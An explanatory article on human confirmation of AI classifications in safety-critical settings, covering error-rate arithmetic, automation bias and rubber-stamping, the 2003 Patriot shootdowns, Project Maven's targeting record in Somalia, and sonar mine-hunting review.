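# Human verification of AI classifications before autonomous action in safety-critical operations

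## How a human check on an AI classification works

A human check is a step at which a person, called the operator, must confirm or reject an AI system's classification before a machine acts on it. The operator may work on site or remotely. Organisations often add this check where a wrong classification can kill people. For example, air-defence software sorts radar tracks into friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft and missiles, and sea-mine survey software sorts sonar echoes into mines and rocks. A driverless taxi has to distinguish a school bus that has stopped for children from one that has parked.

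The human check is a kind of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent or less severe. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A human check is designed for error detection, but those who install one usually hope for synergy. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can introduce new errors, and that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing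 harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a chemical plant sends a robot round its pipework to look for leaks. The robot photographs a pipe joint with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Software uses the pictures to estimate the chance that the joint leaks, as a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above a detection threshold the plant has set, say 0.3, the system reports a leak. Otherwise it reports a sound joint. Reporting a leak that does not exist is a false alarm, and failing to report a real one is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

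Long before the robot set out, the plant's engineers decided which joints the operator would see. A picture of each one appears on a screen in the control room, perhaps with a box around the suspect spot and the score beside it. The operator presses "confirm" or "reject". If the operator confirms a leak, the robot closes a valve and that part of the plant stops.

A fault at any of these steps can spoil the check. A fogged lens, for example, misleads both the software and the operator. Even a very careful operator is limited by the evidence on the screen. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this point about decisions on loans and jobs in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* It says that reviewers who can use only the data that the AI system used are arguably taking no further factors into account, so their review may not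 be meaningful. Similarly, an operator checking the pipe joint who gets only a cropped thermal image can judge whether the software read that image sensibly, but cannot know that the warm patch comes from a steam vent just outside the frame. A second camera angle or a gas reading would reveal it.

The operator also has to answer while the answer can still affect the action. According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on understanding when action is needed and having the control to carry it out. An operator who correctly rejects a leak report ten seconds after the valve has closed understood that intervention was needed but had no control over the closure.

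### Which cases reach the operator

The plant could ask the operator to confirm every label, both "sound" and "leaking", or only the reported leaks. Or it could give the operator a veto, in which case the robot would announce that it will close the valve in thirty seconds and then close it unless the operator objects.

When a robot needs confirmation to close a valve, the valve stays open while the operator is away from the screen, and any real leak continues. With a veto, the robot announces that it will close the valve and does so unless the operator objects in time. A veto is therefore not a human check in the strict sense, because the robot can act without a human response. Its protection also depends on attendance, so an operator who looks in time at half of the announcements will stop only half of the errors that full attendance would have stopped.

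Confirming only the reported leaks saves a great deal of work, but it can't catch a leak that the software missed. The operator never sees the joints that the system called sound, so a more skilled operator or a longer review wouldn't catch it either. Flag-only checking filters out false alarms, but it can also add misses when the operator rejects a real leak.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reviewing American food-assistance payments. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged. In the other, they also gave some of the remaining cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the error target under flag-only review and 25 under combined review. When it flagged all of them, the counts rose to 21 and 27. Flag-only review with all detectable errors flagged did worse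 than combined review with 60% flagged, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error and only ordinary review could find them. These figures come from a simulation of payment errors, but the same reasoning applies directly to leaks.

A scheme with two thresholds is a middle option between reviewing everything and reviewing only flags. Muric and Minton (2026) work out its mathematics in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The system answers "no" on its own below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and a person reviews the cases in between. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that nine in ten joints with a score of 0.9 really leak. A perfect reviewer who checks a joint with score p then removes, on average, a number of errors equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is half an error at a score of 0.5 and one fiftieth of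 an error at 0.02. An operator with time for a hundred reviews should therefore check the hundred joints with scores closest to 0.5.

That rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Muric and Minton note that false alarms and misses can be weighted separately, and weighting misses heavily would move the band towards lower scores. The rule also makes the optimistic assumptions that reviewers are perfect and scores are calibrated. Even if both hold, errors outside the band go uncaught. Among five thousand joints with a score of 0.02, about a hundred would leak, and nobody would check any of them.

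Low confidence scores can help identify which AI classifications a person should check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 test items on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them, or about six in ten. But a system can also be wrong with high confidence, which tends to happen when it meets something unlike its training data. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild of a European Data Protection Supervisor report, lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits, so letting them choose which classifications a person sees can leave confident errors unchecked.

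### When the check lowers the error rate

Whether a check helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the machine's error rate on the cases that the operator reviews, c the chance that the operator catches a wrong label, and w the chance that the operator overturns a right one. Wrong labels that the operator fails to catch leave an error rate of e(1 − c). Right labels that the operator spoils add (1 − e)w. The error rate after the check is the sum:

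e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

A human check can increase the error rate of an accurate AI, because the operator has far more right labels to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose an operator catches 60% of wrong labels and overturns 1% of right ones. If the AI errs 2% of the time, the operator misses errors in 0.8% of cases and introduces new ones in 0.98%. The final error rate is 1.78%, a small improvement for a lot of work. If the AI errs 0.5% of the time, the same operator misses errors in 0.2% of cases and introduces new ones in almost 1%, so the error rate more than doubles, to about 1.2%.

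The check lowers total error only if e is above the break-even point, w/(c + w), which is about 1.6% for this operator. As classifiers improve, a check that used to lower total error can start to raise it unless w also falls.

*Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, attributes worse outcomes both to people who accept a system's suggestions blindly and to people who reject them on principle. In the formula, blind acceptance sets c and w to zero, so the error rate stays at e and the check only adds delay. Rejection on principle raises both c and w, and with a good classifier the rise in w affects the error rate more.

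Measured values of w can be much higher than 1%. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic under time limits of a few seconds. In one arrangement, the AI marked the objects and a person then validated the marks. Out of 3,390 labels, people kept 2,213 right ones and 295 wrong ones, and changed 496 to a right answer and 386 to a wrong one. If all 386 had been right to begin with, people would have corrected 63% of the AI's errors and spoiled 15% of its right labels. Their 882 changes would have added a net 110 right labels, lowering the error rate from 23% to 20%.

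Söffker and Shyshova conclude instead that the AI alone beat every arrangement that included a person. They put its error at 11.3%, against 22% for people working alone and about 30% when people judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider. However, the 11.3% is one minus the detector's mean average precision, a standard score that summarises performance over a range of thresholds, whereas the other figures count wrong labels. The label counts imply an error rate of 23% for the AI, about twice as high. The experiment clearly shows how much a hurried operator can worsen the results, but it does not settle whether removing the operator would have been better.

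Experts with more time also object to correct answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection had overturned a rating, the check would have removed more errors than it introduced only if the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

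Total error is still an incomplete measure, because a false alarm and a miss rarely do equal harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 joints in the plant leak. The base rate, which is the share of cases in which the hazard is present, is then 1%. The software finds 9 of the 10 leaks and raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 51 errors. An operator reviews the 59 reports, correctly rejects 40 of the false alarms and wrongly rejects one real leak. Errors fall from 51 to 12, but misses rise from one to two. If the plant judges that a missed leak does as much damage as 100 needless shutdowns, the review has increased the total damage from the equivalent of 150 shutdowns to 210.

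The same example shows why reviewing flagged joints is useful. At a low base rate, most reports are false alarms, even from a good classifier. Here 50 of the 59 flags are false, so e among the flagged joints is about 85% and an operator has many errors to correct. Among the 941 joints that the software called sound, only one label is wrong. An operator with c at 60% and w at 1% who checked all 941 would have a 60% chance of finding the missed leak and would raise about nine new false alarms. If a missed leak is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, this check is worthwhile, provided the plant can spare the operator for the more than five hours it would take at 20 seconds a joint.

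### Errors that machine and operator share

How much a human check helps depends partly on whether the operator tends to miss the same leaks as the software. Suppose the software misses 10% of leaks and the operator, working alone, also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, so that the leaks the software misses are no harder than average for the operator, both miss only 1% of leaks. If the operator instead misses 60% of the leaks that the software missed, both miss 6%. The operator's overall miss rate can be the same in the two cases, because someone who misses 60% of the software's misses and a little over 4% of the other leaks still misses 10% in total.

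This matters for the formula because c is the chance of catching a label *given that it is wrong*. An operator's general skill is a poor guide to c. The operator in the second case finds 90% of all leaks but catches only 40% of those the AI mislabels, so c is 40%.

Cases that are difficult for an AI are often difficult for the human checking it too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on clinicians who work with AI, gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. It proposes a paired-error audit that scores clinician and model on the same cases and counts how often both fail. As far as its authors know, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not include that count. The proposal is conceptual, and its authors have not yet measured the overlap in a working clinic.

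*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on a different task, telling real images from synthetic ones that might turn up as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and any single model's was between 0.26 and 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The models correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. If two checkers each missed 10% of cases and their errors were correlated to the same degree, a person checking a model's work would reduce the share missed to between 3% and 4%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A second model would reduce it only to between 7% and 9%. These correlations would need to be measured for sonar or radar before being applied there, but they explain why a person can be worth having as a second checker even when another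 AI model would score higher on average.

Designers can also influence how independent the operator's judgement is from the machine's. If both use the same blurred picture, both lack the details hidden by the blur. Giving the operator a different sensor or viewing angle reduces this dependence. Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the machine's label may also help, though the road-traffic experiment suggests that this order has its own problems.

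### The attention budget

So far the operator has had enough time for every review. Now suppose the plant runs four robots, each sending one report a minute, and a proper review takes 20 seconds. Reviewing every report would take 80 seconds of work each minute, which is more than one operator can do. The backlog grows by one report a minute, so after half an hour it holds thirty reports, and a new one will wait ten minutes before the operator opens it.

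To keep up, the operator can cut each review to 15 seconds, but this fills the whole shift and leaves no time for difficult pictures, interruptions or breaks. If the operator spends half the shift driving robots out of corners, only 7.5 seconds remain per report. The plant can hire a second operator, run fewer robots, or raise the detection threshold so that fewer reports arrive, and accept more misses. It can also let a robot go ahead when no answer comes within a minute, but this turns the confirmation into a veto, possibly without anyone having decided to make that change.

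The budget links quantities that designers often set separately. Lowering the threshold to catch more leaks sends the operator more false alarms. Each review then gets shorter, which is likely to lower c. Past some point, rushed reviews cancel out the software's extra sensitivity. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, partly addresses this constraint with its advice that organisations give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task.

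### Complacency, automation bias and rubber-stamping

An operator with too much to do can't watch everything, and most people look away from the machine that is usually right. Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some proper standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

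*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental studies, gives the standard account. It concludes that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This affects experts as well as novices. In the experiments that Merritt and colleagues describe, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. Lower reliability led people to detect more of the automation's failures, though still fewer than people who did the job by hand. Eye-tracking studies found that those who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not help,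 because the problem was where people directed their attention, and the layout did little to change that.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. When a leak detector has been right for weeks and there are alarms to answer, a control-room operator gains little from opening the next picture. Some researchers therefore want to measure complacency against an optimal rate of monitoring, instead of inferring it after an accident. That seems right, because whether an accident happens depends on luck as well as how sensibly the operator checks.

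Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, for instance by confirming a leak when the picture plainly shows a dry joint. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, for instance by walking past a dripping pipe that the software classified as sound. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single attention-based model to explain both. A complacent operator does not look at the picture properly, whereas a biased one may look at it for the full 20 seconds and still give the label more weight.

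Trust is an operator's belief that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the operator's decisions follow the system's output, and it is measured from behaviour. The two often rise and fall together, but not always. Merritt and colleagues point out that workload may draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. For example, an operator may distrust a leak detector but confirm its reports anyway because there is no time to check them. In a widely used 1997 classification, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They found that trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but that interactions between these factors and large differences between individuals make it hard to predict what any one person will do.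 Questionnaire results showing that operators are sceptical of a system are therefore weak evidence that they check its output.

Rubber-stamping means approving classifications without examining them enough to catch errors. It can result from complacency, automation bias, an unmanageable caseload or a manager who discourages delays.

### Telling a real check from a rubber stamp

The approval rate, the share of labels that operators confirm, is the figure organisations most readily have, but it cannot reveal rubber-stamping. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, observes that a high rate of acceptance on first review may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. If a leak detector is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who rejects exactly the wrong labels will have a 98% approval rate, and so will one who rejects one label in fifty at random without checking any.

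They differ in how often they approve wrong labels compared with right ones. The first approves all of the right labels and none of the wrong ones, while the second approves 98% of both. In the formula, the approval rate is 1 − c for wrong labels and 1 − w for right ones, and when the two rates are equal, the operator's answers carry no information about the leaks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* looked for over-reliance by separating the items the model got right from those it got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items the model got right. The gain on the items it got wrong was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and an average over all the items would have hidden this difference.

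To make the comparison, someone has to know which labels were wrong. The plant can send a technician to open a random sample of joints, including some that the software labelled sound. It should also log each override and the reason for it, as the ICO recommends. But good classifiers make few errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, a thousand labels contain about five wrong ones, and whether an operator catches two or four of them is mostly chance.

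For this reason, some tests plant errors, as in *EduPanel*. The ICO suggests a similar method, called mystery shopping, which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Fifty planted errors would be enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 14 percentage points either way. But they would also raise the share of wrong labels in a batch of a thousand from 0.5% to about 5%. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the test probably overstates the operator's usual catch rate.

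## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and later AI targeting

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the software reported an enemy missile where there was none, and the soldiers at the controls believed it. Several inquiries later reconstructed what the crews saw, how long they had and what they could not have known.

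### What a Patriot crew could confirm or veto

Patriot's radar detects an object and sends its measurements to a computer control station, which manages the launch, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The computer classifies the object partly by its flight profile, including its speed, altitude and angle of descent. One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so flies straight at the battery.

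The computer also uses an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. The software treats the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, describes the system's two operating modes. Semi-automatic mode includes a human check, because the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement.

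Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among more ambiguous traffic, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the results that it became complacent and relied on automatic mode more than was justified.

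### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

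Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An operator can't tell from a symbol on a screen how broad the criteria behind it are.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not have shown in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq also used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

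The crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that more information about the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The crew had only a flight profile and an unanswered IFF query, and the software had already used both to classify the aircraft, so even a careful review would probably have led to the same answer.

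Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The British board said they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts this at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

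It is also unclear which mode the battery was using. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that it was in a semi-autonomous mode requiring human approval, and that the operator accepted the wrong identification. Hawley instead attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the Tornado was shot down despite a human check in the strict sense.

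American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from such a mistake.

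### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. This time, a human's misclassification led to the shot. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would have left nobody at the screen to use the veto.

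After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 while this arrangement was in place.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate false missile trajectories, known as ghost tracks.

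The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) uses Central Command's summary to describe what happened next. The battery alerted a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was heading towards the battery and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made the crews at all three posts more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. If the radars' interference produced the false track, the second report did little to confirm the first. Scharre argues that human diversity protects against mass failure because people in the same situation may reach different conclusions. That protection is much weaker when those people all depend on the same faulty data.

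Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Because of the measure meant to provide a second look, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile at the end of its flight and homed in on the jet instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

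Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director, which he thought unwarranted. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline nobody. The television station CBS-11 reported on an Army document, briefly posted online by mistake, which recorded that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that this information had not been shared.

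### What the inquiries found

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This gives the 18% friendly-fire share in Hawley's 2007 report. *Machine Failing* gets 25% by counting the F-16 as a third friendly-fire incident among 12 engagements. Patriot did not fire at the F-16, so 18% is the better measure of how often its shots were wrong.

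The share was high partly because enemy missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. The two wrong engagements were therefore almost a fifth of the engagements, although they occurred at a rate of only about one in 20,500 flights. Neither figure counts the false tracks that the crews rejected, so neither measures how good they were at catching errors.

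The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than planners tended to assume, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

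The same board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot units held fire against six others because of where they were expected to land. Slower confirmation might have saved the two aircraft, but it could also have let a ballistic missile through. That risk is a strong argument for engaging ballistic missiles quickly, but a weaker one for the way the Tornado's crew had to work, since better codes and communications would not have slowed the engagement.

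The Army Research Laboratory took up the question in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked why operators had shown what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team concluded that this trust resulted from decisions made years before the war. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and operators had not learned about it in training. The Army drilled crews in routines and often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, because they did what they were trained to do.

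*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on procurement. Contractors developed the software from fixed specifications, and operators could not test it properly until it was too late to change the basic design. Scharre sees the shootdowns as "normal accidents", failures that become inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts interact quickly and unpredictably. The ghost tracks fit that description fairly well, although the report from Jordan suggests they were not a complete surprise. The IFF problem was well known, so better procurement or maintenance could have addressed it.

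### Hawley's argument about control

Hawley argues that a person at the controls does not necessarily control the decision. Patriot's classification rules work well in clear cases but are unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones, so the hardest cases fall to the operator. These cases come after long periods in which nothing happens, and Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

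In that minute, the operator has to understand the wider situation, know how the software might have gone wrong and decide whether to intervene. Automation makes this harder because people who rarely handle engagements themselves lose practice. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. US policy has long required "positive human control" without defining it, and in his experience organisations could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

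Accidents are a biased sample for judging how much crews contribute, since a false classification that an operator caught would not have led to an inquiry. Hindsight can also make an accident look more predictable than it was, though an unpublished paper Hawley wrote in 1992 partly answers that concern. In it, he warned the Army about its use of automation more than a decade before the accidents. He recalls a member of the later investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq, though this is one man's recollection.

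Hawley wants crews to learn from experience which situations the system handles reliably, practise on difficult cases and accept that it can be wrong. He does not want people to approve every shot because, he says, operators who trusted the automation too little could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

More human involvement can also introduce errors, for example when a display makes correct data hard to use. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued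 for such an indicator during development.

### What changed after 2003

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Patriot launched no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles for it to engage. The absence of further shootdowns is therefore poor evidence that the approval step worked. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval to be practical. The Air Force still held firing authority when he wrote in 2017.

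The British board addressed the missing evidence with recommendations that included better airspace coordination and further work on how the Tornado's IFF failed. The commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should exchange signals after take-off to confirm that its IFF works, and that any IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

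The US Army also revised Patriot's software and tested a larger command post, called a Fire Coordination Center, to give crews a fuller picture than two people in a van could assemble. In a 2006 operational test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. But the test unit's training had gone badly, so it is unclear whether the new design was at fault.

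By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system was not always right. It had added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to question a track's classification. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The changes addressed the right weaknesses, but there is little evidence that they fixed them.

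### Project Maven and the review of targets

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other images. The technology company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines data from different streams on one display to speed up decisions. Maven helps people choose targets, whereas Patriot can also launch the weapon. A person reviewing a Maven detection therefore has to decide whether the software has identified an object correctly and whether that object is a lawful target.

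A 2019 strike in Syria shows why the second decision matters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the strike, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm.

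The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. According to Manson, a person ordered the strike after an AI detection. If Barakat's account is true, the software may have correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was in judging who was inside. There is no public information on how long the commander had, what the display showed or whether anyone had other evidence about the passengers.

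The same questions apply to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A military's use of Maven throughout a campaign would not show that Maven selected a particular building. A mistaken strike could result from an image classifier's error, an outdated target list or a person's misreading. To judge the human check, investigators would need to know what label, if any, the software gave the building and what other evidence the reviewer had.

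### What the Somalia figures can show

Shabibi's investigation compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. The Intercept also published it in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures, which cover the two years before and the two years after.

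| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52. But Maven may have caused some of the increase in strikes, because the programme was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Adjusting for the number of strikes could therefore hide some of the harm that concerns the critics.

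Any of several other changes could have increased civilian deaths without Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The looser rules applied to about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

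The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to at least 104, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the two counts evidently include different incidents. Both are far higher than the official count, which makes it hard to agree on how much harm there was, let alone what caused it.

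The critics' most defensible claim is that no evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. Bot Mutiny notes that the investigation names other causes for the increase and does not establish that Maven caused it. Bot Mutiny also cites Manson's finding that the first Maven models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, where the models had trained on thousands of hours of local drone footage.

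Supporters argue that better detection makes strikes more precise. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The published investigation includes no response from the Pentagon, but earlier in 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which secures its use across the military. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot test the claim that it protects civilians.

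Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would be of little use in measuring the effect of human review, because the comparison is between periods with and without Maven, not between Maven with and without human review. Strike records also omit the targets that reviewers rejected, so they cannot be used to count the software errors that people caught. Measuring the effect of review would require a record of every AI detection, including the rejected ones, with the evidence the reviewer had, how long the review took, and a later finding of what was really there.

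## Sonar operators hunting sea mines

Unlike a Patriot crew, which had three minutes at most to judge a track, a sonar operator hunting sea mines usually works from a recording and can go back to a doubtful object. The difficulty is the amount to review, because the operator searches long stretches of seabed that mostly contain no mines, helped by software that navies deliberately set to mark many harmless objects.

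### From sonar scan to diver

An unmanned vehicle travels over the search area while its sonar sends out sound and records the echoes. A mine on the seabed appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it, and many rocks and fish traps look much the same.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has described how operators looked for mines with the Remote Minehunting System, which the US Navy cancelled in 2016. After the vehicle returned, they moved data from its removable hard drive to an analysis station and marked the contacts (detected objects) that looked like mines. One pass could not show whether these were mines, so sailors planned further passes over the same area to check whether contacts floating in the water were still there and to try to identify those on the bottom. Floating contacts that were still there went to another system for identification and disposal. In a 2015 trial,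 that system received several contacts that were all the same mine.

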